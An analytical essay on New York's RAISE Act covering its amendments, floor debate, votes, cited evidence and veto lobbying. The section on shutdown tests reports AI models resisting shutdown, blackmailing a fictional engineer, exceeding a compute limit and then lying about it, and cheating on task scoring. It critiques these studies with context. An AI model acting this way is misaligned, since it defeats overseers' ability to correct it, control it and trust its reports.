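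The Consumer Technology Association objected to the audit requirement, arguing that "an adequate industry of such auditors does not yet exist" and that nobody had agreed on the standards they should apply. This objection matches the B print more closely than any other, because that version dropped the whole requirement. The sponsors could instead have postponed the audits for a year or two to give a market time to form, and a legal requirement might have helped create one. The association's memorandum is dated too late to have prompted the deletion by itself, but the association or others may have made the same point to Bores earlier.

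The joint letter objected that the bill would make New York a national regulator of developers. The A print added a clause limiting the Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This excluded very few models, since almost any large commercial model has users in New York.

The signatories asked why the state would exempt Empire AI, its own university computing project, if such models were inherently dangerous. The bill exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities and does not mention Empire AI. The objection is still fair, since a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a university built it. But few academic projects could spend $100 million on training, so the exemption probably weakened the bill only slightly.

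As an alternative, R Street Institute and the other signatories proposed rules against specific misuses of AI, along with research, industry best practices and the enforcement of existing laws. This would leave most of the burden on whoever misuses a model. That works well for fraud, where the police can catch the criminal and a court can order compensation for the victims. It works badly for a weapon that kills thousands of people, because punishment comes too late and there may be no one left to pay damages.

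### The Assembly debate

On 12 June Bores answered questions on the Assembly floor for about 90 minutes. Most of his questioners were Republicans, and many of their questions were about what the bill covered.

Jake Blumencranz asked about the threshold of 100 casualties. If a model brought down a plane, he said, the bill would treat the crash as a critical harm with 110 people on board but not with 87. Bores replied that existing law already dealt with liability after a disaster, and that developers would use the number to identify which extreme cases to plan and test for in advance. Blumencranz called the number "a little arbitrary", and Bores agreed that any number involves a choice.

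Bores could have given a stronger answer. The threshold limits the deployment ban but not the duty to report safety incidents. An event counts as a safety incident if it gives evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, however few people it hurts. If a model autonomously crashed a plane, killing 87 people, its developer would almost certainly have to report it within 72 hours.

Brian Maher asked whether a company could be penalised for using a spreadsheet to sort 500 businesses by name, since the order might disadvantage an ethnic group whose names came late in the alphabet. Bores said it could not, because the bill created no new right to sue, a spreadsheet was not artificial intelligence under its definition, no spreadsheet came near the computing threshold, and the bill contained nothing about discrimination. He said bias was a real problem, but one for other legislation to address.

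Lester Chang, who mentioned his training in cybersecurity, saw uses for AI in marketing, fashion and animation. "But I don't see deaths," he said. The dangers he recognised were scams and the theft of secrets and money. Bores said he was more concerned about bioterrorism and was excited by AI's promise for cyber defence. Most scams and thefts fall outside the bill because people direct them, and because the damage rarely reaches $1 billion.

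When Michael Novakhov asked what problems the bill was meant to prevent, Bores again began with bioterrorism. He then described tests in which models had resisted being shut down, even blackmailing their developers. He did not have these recent results when he wrote about the survey and the pause letter in March. They were more relevant to the bill than the survey was, because its definition of critical harm covers two routes, weapons and models acting on their own, and the May amendments had added a model's ability to evade control to what developers must test for.

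Other members asked whether New York should act at all. Mary Beth Walsh suggested that a federal law would be better, and Bores agreed that he would like one. When she asked whether the bill would help or hinder AI development in the state, he said it would help by protecting companies from their own mistakes. Daniel Norber worried that the bill might frighten the public by bringing to mind the film *Terminator 2*, and asked whether existing federal agencies could do the job. Bores said that was a question for the party that controlled those agencies, which was then Norber's party. Steven Otis, a Democrat, spoke in favour of the bill.

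Bores had two main replies to objections about cost. He repeatedly cited AI developers' calls for regulation, which are reasonable evidence that they accepted rules in principle, but not that they accepted the rules in this bill. He also several times cited an opponent's estimate that complying would take one full-time employee. The estimate probably came from a memorandum by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

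An opponent has no obvious reason to understate the cost, so the estimate deserves some weight, but it is still one analyst's figure. If it was right, the bill was cheap. If ten companies each paid $300,000 a year for that employee, the total would be $3 million a year. By the expected-value formula, spending that much to prevent a $1 billion harm breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of the harm by 0.3 percentage points. For a $100 billion harm, the break-even reduction is 0.003 percentage points. However, one salary may not cover the cost of new safeguards or a delayed release, which worried the industry most.

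### The votes

On 12 June the Senate took the bill out of the Internet and Technology Committee, where it had been since March, sent it through the Rules Committee and passed it by 58 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the Senate's bill later that day by 119 to 22.

Two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, co-sponsored the bill, and given the size of the Democratic majorities, more than a dozen Republicans in each house must have voted for it. Both houses passed it with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto (42 votes in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly). That gave the sponsors some leverage with Hochul, although members who voted for the bill in June might not have voted to override her veto months later.

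The margins are weaker evidence that legislators had examined the details. New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the stenographic record for that day, shows how quickly a bill can pass when no senator has it laid aside. The secretary reads its title and the clause that sets its effective date, and the roll call follows. That afternoon senators passed one change to the alcohol law and one to the vehicle law this way, each by 55 to 0. According to WXXI News (2025), the RAISE Act was one of hundreds of bills lawmakers passed in the last days of the session.

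After the Senate vote, Gounardes compared the bill to rules for cars, asking, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). The comparison supports the idea that makers of a dangerous product should take precautions, but it fits the bill less well than he implied. Regulators decide what a seatbelt must withstand and can test one in a crash, whereas the RAISE Act left each company to decide what its safeguards should be.

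### Out-of-date descriptions of the bill

Bores changed the evidence in his sponsor memorandum before the vote, but the published summaries don't show whether he did so for the A print in May or the B print in June.

An Assembly press release on 13 June still mentioned third-party review, which the sponsors had removed four days earlier. WXXI News made the same error on 16 June, reporting that a third party would review the companies' safety protocols. The same report correctly named both the homeland security division and the attorney general as recipients, a detail that appeared only in the B print, so it combined two versions of the bill.

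## The evidence the sponsors cited at passage

On 12 June 2025, the day both houses passed the bill, Gounardes's office published a press release on the New York State Senate website that summarized the sponsors' evidence in one paragraph. The release links to five sources from the first four months of 2025: an international scientific report on AI risk, a *New York Times* article, a Microsoft post about cybercrime, and two OpenAI documents. These sources covered what AI models could do and how people were misusing them, whereas in March Bores had relied on a letter and a survey from 2023 recording the fears of people in the field.

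Gounardes also wrote that AI is evolving faster than any technology in human history. He gave no source for this claim, and it would be hard to test.

### The International AI Safety Report

Gounardes wrote that this report had warned of several harms from "near-future AI systems". The passage he quoted lists large effects on the labour market, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and a loss of human control over AI. He copied the list accurately but added "near-future" himself.

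The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) grew out of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the project, and 96 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The panel only advised, and Bengio and the writers had full control of the content, although Gounardes described the report as "led by a panel of expert advisors".

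The contributors disagreed about much of the subject. They included Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about the technology. They summarised existing research up to 5 December 2024, but ran no experiments and recommended no policies.

In their main findings, Bengio and colleagues express uncertainty in words rather than probabilities. The amount of evidence for the four harms in the quotation varied widely. The bill covered only some of them, and only if they reached its threshold for critical harm.

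| Harm in the quotation | State of the evidence in January 2025 | Covered by the June 2025 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale labour market impacts | Many people could lose their jobs, but many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the loss | No |
| AI-enabled hacking | Models could do tasks of low and medium complexity; it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more | Only if a model acted with no meaningful human intervention |
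| AI-enabled biological attacks | Models gave some useful instructions and troubleshooting; a real attempt still needed substantial resources and expertise | Yes, if the attack was a foreseeable result of the developer's activities |
| Losing control of AI | Broad agreement that current systems could not cause this; views on the next several years ran from "implausible" to "likely" | Yes, if the model's conduct would be a serious crime |

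The list comes from the report's fifth key finding, which covers further risks for which evidence is "gradually emerging". The fourth covers harms that are "already well established", such as scams, sexual images made without consent, biased answers and privacy violations. Immediately after the list, Bengio and colleagues note that experts interpret this evidence differently. Some think the risks are decades away, while others expect harm to whole societies within a few years. By adding "near-future", Gounardes attributed the second group's view to all the experts.

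The report did give him grounds for expecting fast change. Bengio and colleagues estimated that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023. A hundred times the computing power used for GPT-4, which was released in 2023, would be about ten times the bill's threshold. They did not promise that ability would grow at the same rate as computing power, and wrote that progress over the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

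A different passage would have supported the sponsors' case better. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave a society unprepared. They also list questions that researchers broadly agree need answers, including how policymakers can get information about AI that bears on public safety. Requiring safety plans and incident reports is a reasonable way to get that information. The same argument gives less support to the ban on deploying a dangerous model, because a mistaken ban does far more harm than an unnecessary report.

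The sponsors continued to cite the 2025 report, and a later release on the New York State Senate site linked to it alongside the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped prepare, again separates present from possible harms, stating that some risks have already caused documented harm while others remain uncertain but could be severe. It also warns, more sharply than the 2025 edition, that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. The R Street Institute and the other signatories of the joint letter had made much the same complaint about the RAISE Act.

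Bengio added a note to the 2025 edition because OpenAI released early results for o3 after the writers had finished. The model outperformed every earlier one on several hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio wrote that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks from it. OpenAI published its own assessment in April, and Gounardes quoted it.

### OpenAI's biology tests

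OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April 2025 with the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), its own report on their abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Gounardes wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, its newest model could help experts with the "operational planning" needed to recreate a known biological threat, and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

Both quotations come from the summary of the card's biology section. They refer to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold in the first area if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of the three areas.

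OpenAI based the biology rating on four sets of questions. It used some of them to test "helpful-only" versions of the models. OpenAI had trained these versions for internal use to answer every request, even an unsafe one, so they show what a model knows when it doesn't refuse.

| Test | Human scores | Model results |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | None given | Helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage; the versions closest to release refused all the operational planning |
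| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that had gone wrong | 40% on average | Every model scored higher, including the older GPT-4o |
| 108 written questions on faulty laboratory protocols | 42% median and 54% consensus, from 19 scientists with PhDs | All scored below 54%; only helpful-only o3 with web access beat 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people usually get only from working in the field | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | None reached 80%; all but the older o3-mini beat 63% |

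The models did best on multiple-choice questions, where they beat most individual experts. Nearly all scored below the median scientist on the protocol questions, which required them to work out and write down a fix. Those questions are closer to the situation of someone with a failed experiment, who has no list of possible answers. The virology test also did little to separate new models from old ones, since GPT-4o had already passed the human average.

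In these tests, OpenAI measured what the models knew and inferred how much they would help a person with little training. No novice took part, and nobody made anything. The inference is plausible, because a novice's first problem is often not knowing what to do. But laboratory work also depends on manual skill, materials and patience, which a question-and-answer test doesn't measure.

OpenAI wrote that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might draw out more ability. It added that a model with web access could look up published answers, which would make it seem more capable than it was. Scores on the first test were close to the maximum, so the test would soon stop distinguishing between models.

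Gounardes quoted OpenAI accurately but left out three qualifications. OpenAI wrote directly after its sentence about experts that the risk was limited because such people already have the expertise. Its sentence about novices has the word "meaningfully" before "help". The company had rated the model below High. OpenAI also wrote, in the version of its *Preparedness Framework* under which it rated o3, that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks.

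He also left out the sentence that best supported his case, in which OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future" and was spending more on safeguards to prepare. That forecast would have been more useful than the finding about experts to a legislator deciding whether to require safety plans.

OpenAI had first used the phrase "on the cusp" before April, in the system card for deep research, a tool it had released earlier that year. The U.S. AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute had early access to o3 to test its biological abilities, but the biology section reports only OpenAI's own results.

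The card does include an outside test of cybersecurity, but it gives little support to the sponsors' warnings about automated crime. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave o3 a range of hacking challenges, and the model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In OpenAI's own simulations of an attack on a small company's network, neither model succeeded without being given part of the solution.

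### Whether novices got the help

OpenAI repeated its forecast six days after the vote. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported on 18 June that company executives expected forthcoming models to reach the High level and were particularly concerned about people with little understanding of biology. In July the company released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI wrote in the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

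If the sponsors' claim was that OpenAI's models would soon reach the company's own danger level, it came true about five weeks later. But OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution, without having shown that any novice would succeed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions planned laboratory studies that could have tested this by having novices attempt harmless proxy tasks.

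In a randomized trial of this kind published in 2026, researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Those percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

The AI group did no better, but nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit. By a standard calculation, a trial with 76 or 77 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 22%. If AI had doubled the success rate to 13%, a trial this size would have missed the effect about 70% of the time. The trial could have ruled out a very large improvement in what novices can do, but not a modest one, which could still matter if thousands of people were using AI to try to make a weapon.

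The trial also didn't test OpenAI's claim about experts, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models. Still, it is the closest test of the sentence Gounardes quoted, because the researchers compared people who had AI with people who did not. Their result suggests that in mid-2025 a beginner's main obstacle was carrying out the work, and that a model's high score on a written test was little indication of whether the beginner would get past it.

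### Tests in which models resisted shutdown

On the Assembly floor, Bores described tests in which models had resisted being shut down. Gounardes's release does not mention the tests, but the claim became part of the public case for the bill. TechRepublic's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2025), a November explainer, quotes an unnamed report as saying that models had been seen "preventing themselves from being shut down despite explicit instructions to the contrary".

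The wording closely fits experiments that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published in May 2025. The researchers explicitly told each model to allow the shutdown. Among OpenAI's models, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. As the statement says, some models did sometimes prevent their shutdown, but a reader would not guess from it that most models complied in every run.

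Critics argued that the experimenters had given the models conflicting instructions by also asking them to finish a set of tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown took priority. On that account, o3 had given the wrong instruction more weight and had no wish to survive. A model that ignores an order to stop is a safety problem either way, but clearer instructions can fix a confused model and might not fix one that was protecting itself.

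Bores's other example, blackmail, has similar limits. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of one test scenario. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the rate doesn't show how often the model would make such threats in ordinary use.

The system card the sponsors cited contained better-documented examples. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and, when an administrator asked about it, claimed to have stayed within the original allowance. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that o3 tried to cheat on the scoring of about 1% of its tasks. On one task, its cheating succeeded in 5 of 24 runs. Neither organisation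 thought these results meant that o3 posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Apollo expected smaller harms, such as a model hiding a mistake that led to faulty code.

A year later, in July 2026, Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* repeated the shutdown claim without giving the rates at which it happened. It reported that models had been "caught" copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling an off switch. The article covered a federal bill proposed after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

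Evidence of this kind most directly supports a legal duty to be able to shut a model down, which Bores had left out of the RAISE Act. The Act's closest provision is the May amendment on testing whether a model could evade control.

### Surveillance, scams and a cybercrime network

Gounardes also cited harm that had already happened. He wrote that people had used American AI models for "citizen surveillance in China", for scams run from Cambodia and in a "global cybercrime network".

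The first two cases come originally from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published on 21 February 2025. It contains eight case studies of misuse that OpenAI had found and stopped. The others include a deceptive employment scheme, influence campaigns and several cyber attackers.

OpenAI was more cautious about the surveillance case than Gounardes. *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"* (Weilage, 2025) quotes the company as describing an "apparent surveillance operation" by people who seemed to be in China and who used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American laboratory. The *New York Times* article that Gounardes linked described a tool for monitoring anti-Chinese posts on social media in Western countries, so the phrase "citizen surveillance in China" misstates where the targeted posts were.

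The scam was a "romance-baiting" scheme, in which a criminal builds a relationship with someone online and then persuades them to hand over money for a false investment. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that the network often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

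The third case comes from a post Microsoft published on 27 February. It described a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, bypassed their safeguards and sold access to others. Buyers could make illicit material, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Gounardes's phrase "global cybercrime network" is Microsoft's. It probably suggests hacking to most readers, but the group's main product was access to an image generator.

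These reports are credible because the companies could see the user accounts involved, but they don't show how common such misuse is. A company can report only the misuse it detects, chooses which cases to publish, and doesn't usually say how many harmless users it has for comparison. OpenAI's later totals have the same limitation. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or roughly two a month. That number could rise because criminals were using AI more or because OpenAI had hired more investigators.

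The case reports are better evidence of how much AI adds to a crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) states that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models at different stages. In the scam, for example, AI improved the messages, but the criminals still had to find the victims, run the accounts and collect the money.

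### How the kinds of evidence compare

Bengio and colleagues compared many studies and recorded where experts disagreed, which a single company's report can't do. But their review was six months old when the legislature voted, and the field had changed since. It also relied on other people's measurements. To show that biological risk was growing, they noted that one major AI company had raised its rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". They did not name the company, but it was almost certainly OpenAI, which had rated its o1 models "medium" in 2024. Part of the international report's evidence on biology therefore came from the same company, using the same kind of test, as the system card that Gounardes cited a few lines later, so the two were not fully independent warnings.

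A developer's own tests are more direct. Only the developer can easily test a version of the model with no refusals, and it can do so before release. But it has reasons to rate its models either too low or too high. A High rating obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, which cost money and may annoy customers. On the other hand, announcing that a model is nearly capable of something dangerous also advertises how capable it is. OpenAI chose the questions, set the threshold and decided what to publish, and outsiders could check very little of it.

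The bill would not have given the public much more information. The A print, on the New York State Senate site, required a developer to keep records of its test results but not to publish them, and the B print did not add a duty to publish. The system card that the sponsors quoted on the day of the vote was published voluntarily, and publishing its biology scores would have remained voluntary under the bill.

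Unlike the other two sources, case reports record what people have done outside a laboratory. They establish that a kind of misuse is possible and show how it works, but they can't reliably show how often it happens or reveal a danger that no one has yet tried to exploit.

The most important question was whether a model makes a mass-casualty attack more likely. None of the five sources tested this by comparing people who had a model with people who did not. The 2026 trial made that comparison for one narrow task, but it came after the legislature had voted and Hochul had signed the bill.

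### Whether present misuse supports a law about mass-casualty harm

One industry objection, made in a May 2025 letter from the R Street Institute and other groups, was that the bill would hold developers liable for "unpredictable or theoretical harms". Gounardes could cite the three cases to reply that people were already misusing American models, and that the companies themselves had documented it.

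The reply is inadequate because the bill did not address these harms. It covered harms caused by weapons or by models acting on their own, at a scale of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. None of the three schemes involved a weapon, and people planned and ran all of them, so the clause on autonomous models would not have applied. The bill probably didn't cover the models used either, since the schemes came to light in February and Bores said in March that it covered no model existing at the time.

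The cases also don't make a catastrophe seem much more likely. Scammers would use a chatbot to polish their English whether or not it could also help someone make a virus, so their scams are almost no evidence that it could. The biology tests, despite their limits, are much better evidence about that ability.

If anything, scams and fake images fit the industry groups' alternative of laws against specific misuses. But such laws would be hard to enforce in these cases because New York's police can't easily arrest people in Cambodia or China. The developers are American companies that a New York court can reach, and in the OpenAI cases the developer found the accounts and closed them. This is a fair argument for placing some duties on developers, and it applies to weapons as well as fraud.

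The Microsoft case also shows that determined people get past safeguards. A group obtained customers' credentials and sold access to strangers, so a safety plan should not assume that all users are honest. The case supports the bill's requirements for cybersecurity and for testing how a model could be misused, even though the harm was far below the threshold.

The three cases are most relevant to the bill's incident-reporting requirement, since lawmakers knew about them only because companies had chosen to publish them. Yet the RAISE Act would probably not have required a report on any of them. It covered the unauthorised use of a frontier model, which fairly describes what Microsoft found, but only where the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A network that sold access to an image generator would be unlikely to meet that test.

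## The campaign for and against a signature, June to December 2025

After the votes on 12 June 2025, Bores and Gounardes had only Hochul left to persuade, and she had until the end of the year to decide. Before the votes, they had argued mainly that the danger was real. Afterwards, they argued that there was little time to pass a law, that AI companies had accepted similar duties in Europe, and that other industries had long followed such rules.

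### The California report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave the sponsors a new source five days after the vote. It set out principles for states that want to regulate the most capable models. Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They took no position on any bill, but they mentioned New York's in a passage on state bills that would require annual outside audits. Bores and Gounardes had deleted that requirement eight days before the report came out.

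Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence for a policy can include predictions of harm as well as harm that has already happened. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. For AI, they would rely on simulations, tests that try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with past technologies.

They compare the histories of the internet, tobacco and oil. The internet's designers built its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Academics were warning about security by the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's runaway program got into 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. By the time the network was commercial, the weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, and paid for public statements that cast doubt on it. Oil companies modelled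 global warming fairly accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The tobacco and oil companies knew about the dangers well before regulators could prove them, which is a good reason to make companies disclose what they know.

The histories are weaker support for restricting a product early. The danger turned out to be real in all three, so they can't show how often early warnings prove false. Some of the numbers are also questionable. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of the internet's insecurity at millions of dollars a year, but also put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

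The California Report on Frontier AI Policy said that evidence of weapons risks and of models escaping control had grown since its March draft, much of it from the developers themselves. It quoted in full the OpenAI passage about novices that Gounardes had used on 12 June, including the forecast he left out. It also said that Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out needing them, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks.

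An index that Bommasani and colleagues cite gave the main developers average scores in 2024 of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects on society. The report recommends that companies publish their safety practices, their security measures and the tests they run before release. Bommasani and colleagues thought most of this would be cheap, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

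They also thought publication was not enough, because a company can mislead people about its own product. They wanted outside researchers to be free to test models without fear of legal action, and suggested protecting employees who report a risk even when nobody has broken a law. The March text contained that employee protection and an annual audit, but the June text contained neither. The report the sponsors cited therefore supported their original bill better than the version Hochul was considering.

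Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to start with a short, tightly defined list of reportable incidents and revise it as reports arrive. Developers would be required to report, while users could do so voluntarily. They warn that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it, and that an agency needs staff to read the reports. A federal system for reporting cyber incidents was estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

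The June text follows the first part of this advice, with a short list of events and a 72-hour deadline. It has no channel for users, and it leaves changes to the list to the legislature. It relies mainly on the threat of a fine to deal with companies that keep quiet.

In a press release on 31 July, and again in August, the sponsors wrote of a "growing consensus among experts" that the window for addressing severe risks "may close soon". They cited one line from the California report as support: "the opportunity to establish effective AI governance frameworks may not remain open indefinitely".

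The quotation is accurate, but it doesn't support the sentence before it, because one report is not a consensus and a window that won't stay open forever may still be open for years. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that delay would be extremely harmful if the people who predict the most extreme risks are right, "and we are uncertain if they will be". They argued that rules are harder to change once an industry has grown up around its early choices. That was a fair argument for signing a bill in 2025, but it didn't mean Hochul had to sign by a particular date.

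### The argument from Europe

On 21 August the sponsors cited the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission had published in July. The code tells developers how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In a statement on the State Senate's website (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*), the sponsors noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had signed the code voluntarily. Opponents had claimed that the most advanced developers couldn't follow rules like the RAISE Act's, and the sponsors wrote that the signatures showed "that was always a lie".

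This argument depends on how similar the duties are. The relevant chapter of the Code, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most powerful models.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | In general, those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some distilled models |
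| Safety plan | Sent to the EU's AI Office; the developer publishes a summary where needed | Published with redactions and sent to two state offices |
| Decision to release | Developer must find the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions | None |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 72 hours |
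| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $10 million, then $30 million |

The sponsors were right about the safety plan. A company that could satisfy the Code could meet New York's requirements with little extra work, since the Code covers more models and demands more testing. New York was stricter in two respects, though neither seems hard to manage. It required companies to publish the plan itself, and it set a shorter deadline for reporting most kinds of incident. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

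The argument's weak point is the word "voluntary". The AI Act binds developers who sell in Europe whether or not they sign the Code, and signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply. OpenAI's signature therefore shows that it preferred the Code to proving its compliance another way, but not that it would have accepted these duties if it had been free to refuse them. The signatures were also only weeks old, so they recorded what companies had promised but not yet what they had done.

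The "dozens" included many small firms to which the safety chapter didn't apply. Meta, one of the few companies the RAISE Act would have covered, publicly refused to sign.

The European comparison also did not address the dispute about liability. The Code lets a developer judge its own risks by its own criteria, under the supervision of the EU's regulator. Under the June text, New York's attorney general could ask a court to rule that a release had been unreasonable. A company might therefore find the Code workable and still fear the New York bill.

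### Buildings, asbestos and cars

In November, Bores wrote an opinion article with Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) wrote that building codes make construction safe without stopping it, and that the Act would be to AI "what asbestos and lead inspections are to construction".

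The comparison with building codes is a response to the claim that rules stop an industry from growing. Bommasani and colleagues use it the same way, noting that builders put up homes every day under very detailed rules. But they add that the codes took much trial and error to develop. California can fix the height of a stair at 7.5 inches because there is a long history of people falling on stairs. A developer writing a safety plan in 2025 had almost no record of accidents to learn from, and the bill set no comparably specific safety standard.

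Asbestos is a worse comparison. An asbestos inspector looks for a known substance with a known effect, can say whether it is present, and usually has no stake in the result. The June text had no equivalent of an inspector, so the comparison would have suited the March text, with its annual audit, much better.

Both sides drew analogies to cars. Comparing AI to a car without brakes or seatbelts, as Gounardes did after the Senate vote, assumes that everyone knows which part is missing and that the part works. Bommasani and colleagues report that seatbelts have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year. But Volvo introduced the modern seatbelt in 1959, nine years before the federal government required belts in new cars, and no comparable device existed for AI models. The history is more useful on public opinion, since 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear seatbelts in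 1984.

Bores and Spence also wrote that in experiments AI systems "often" threaten engineers to avoid being shut down. That overstates results like those from Anthropic's blackmail test, which used a specially designed scenario.

### The case for a veto

The industry's first letters reached Hochul quickly. On 17 June NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked her to veto the bill. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had both signed the May joint letter published by R Street Institute, and both repeated its main complaint, that developers would have to answer for what other people did with their models. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) added a comparison with a word processor, whose maker isn't liable when a criminal uses it to write a fraudulent letter. But a word processor adds almost nothing to a fraud, and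 the June text held a developer responsible only if its own activities had been a substantial factor in the harm.

Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, objected to "perilously ambiguous" phrases in the bill, such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections". Courts apply the word "reasonable" every day, usually by looking at what careful people in the same trade do. Frontier developers had only a few years of practice for a court to examine, so a company would have had trouble predicting how it would rule.

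The obvious remedy is to write exact rules, but the industry opposed those too. The May letter that NetChoice signed warned against fixed documents and checklists that would soon be out of date. A legislature can't completely avoid both vague rules and outdated ones, but it can reduce both problems by setting exact rules where it knows enough, as with the 72-hour deadline, and limiting penalties where it doesn't.

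Hedger also argued that a duty to describe how a company will "reduce the risk of critical harm" forces it to express opinions, contrary to the First Amendment. He cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court in the West treated a California duty to write about the harms of websites as a burden on speech. That court's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York, although a judge there might find them persuasive. Bommasani and colleagues write that courts usually distinguish "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures, which they tend to uphold, from highly subjective ones. On that test, a report that someone stole a model's weights looks safe, but a plan that explains why a company thinks its protections are adequate is more open to challenge. The objection was serious, and the sponsors did not answer it in their summer statements.

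Hedger warned that companies would face a different set of rules in each state. This conflict was hypothetical in June 2025, when no state had enacted a law of this kind, but became less so on 29 September, when Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. New York could then either follow California or impose different duties on the same few companies. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that states align their rules to keep compliance costs down, while insisting that a state must still protect its residents.

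According to Hedger, the bill would slow AI research in New York and put companies based there at a disadvantage. The second claim misreads the bill, which covered models used in New York wherever their developers were. A laboratory that moved to New Jersey would still have been covered unless it stopped serving New Yorkers. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, an industry campaign page from the American Innovators Network, claims that the law would hand the market to entrenched technology companies, but the bill's duties fell almost entirely on those companies.

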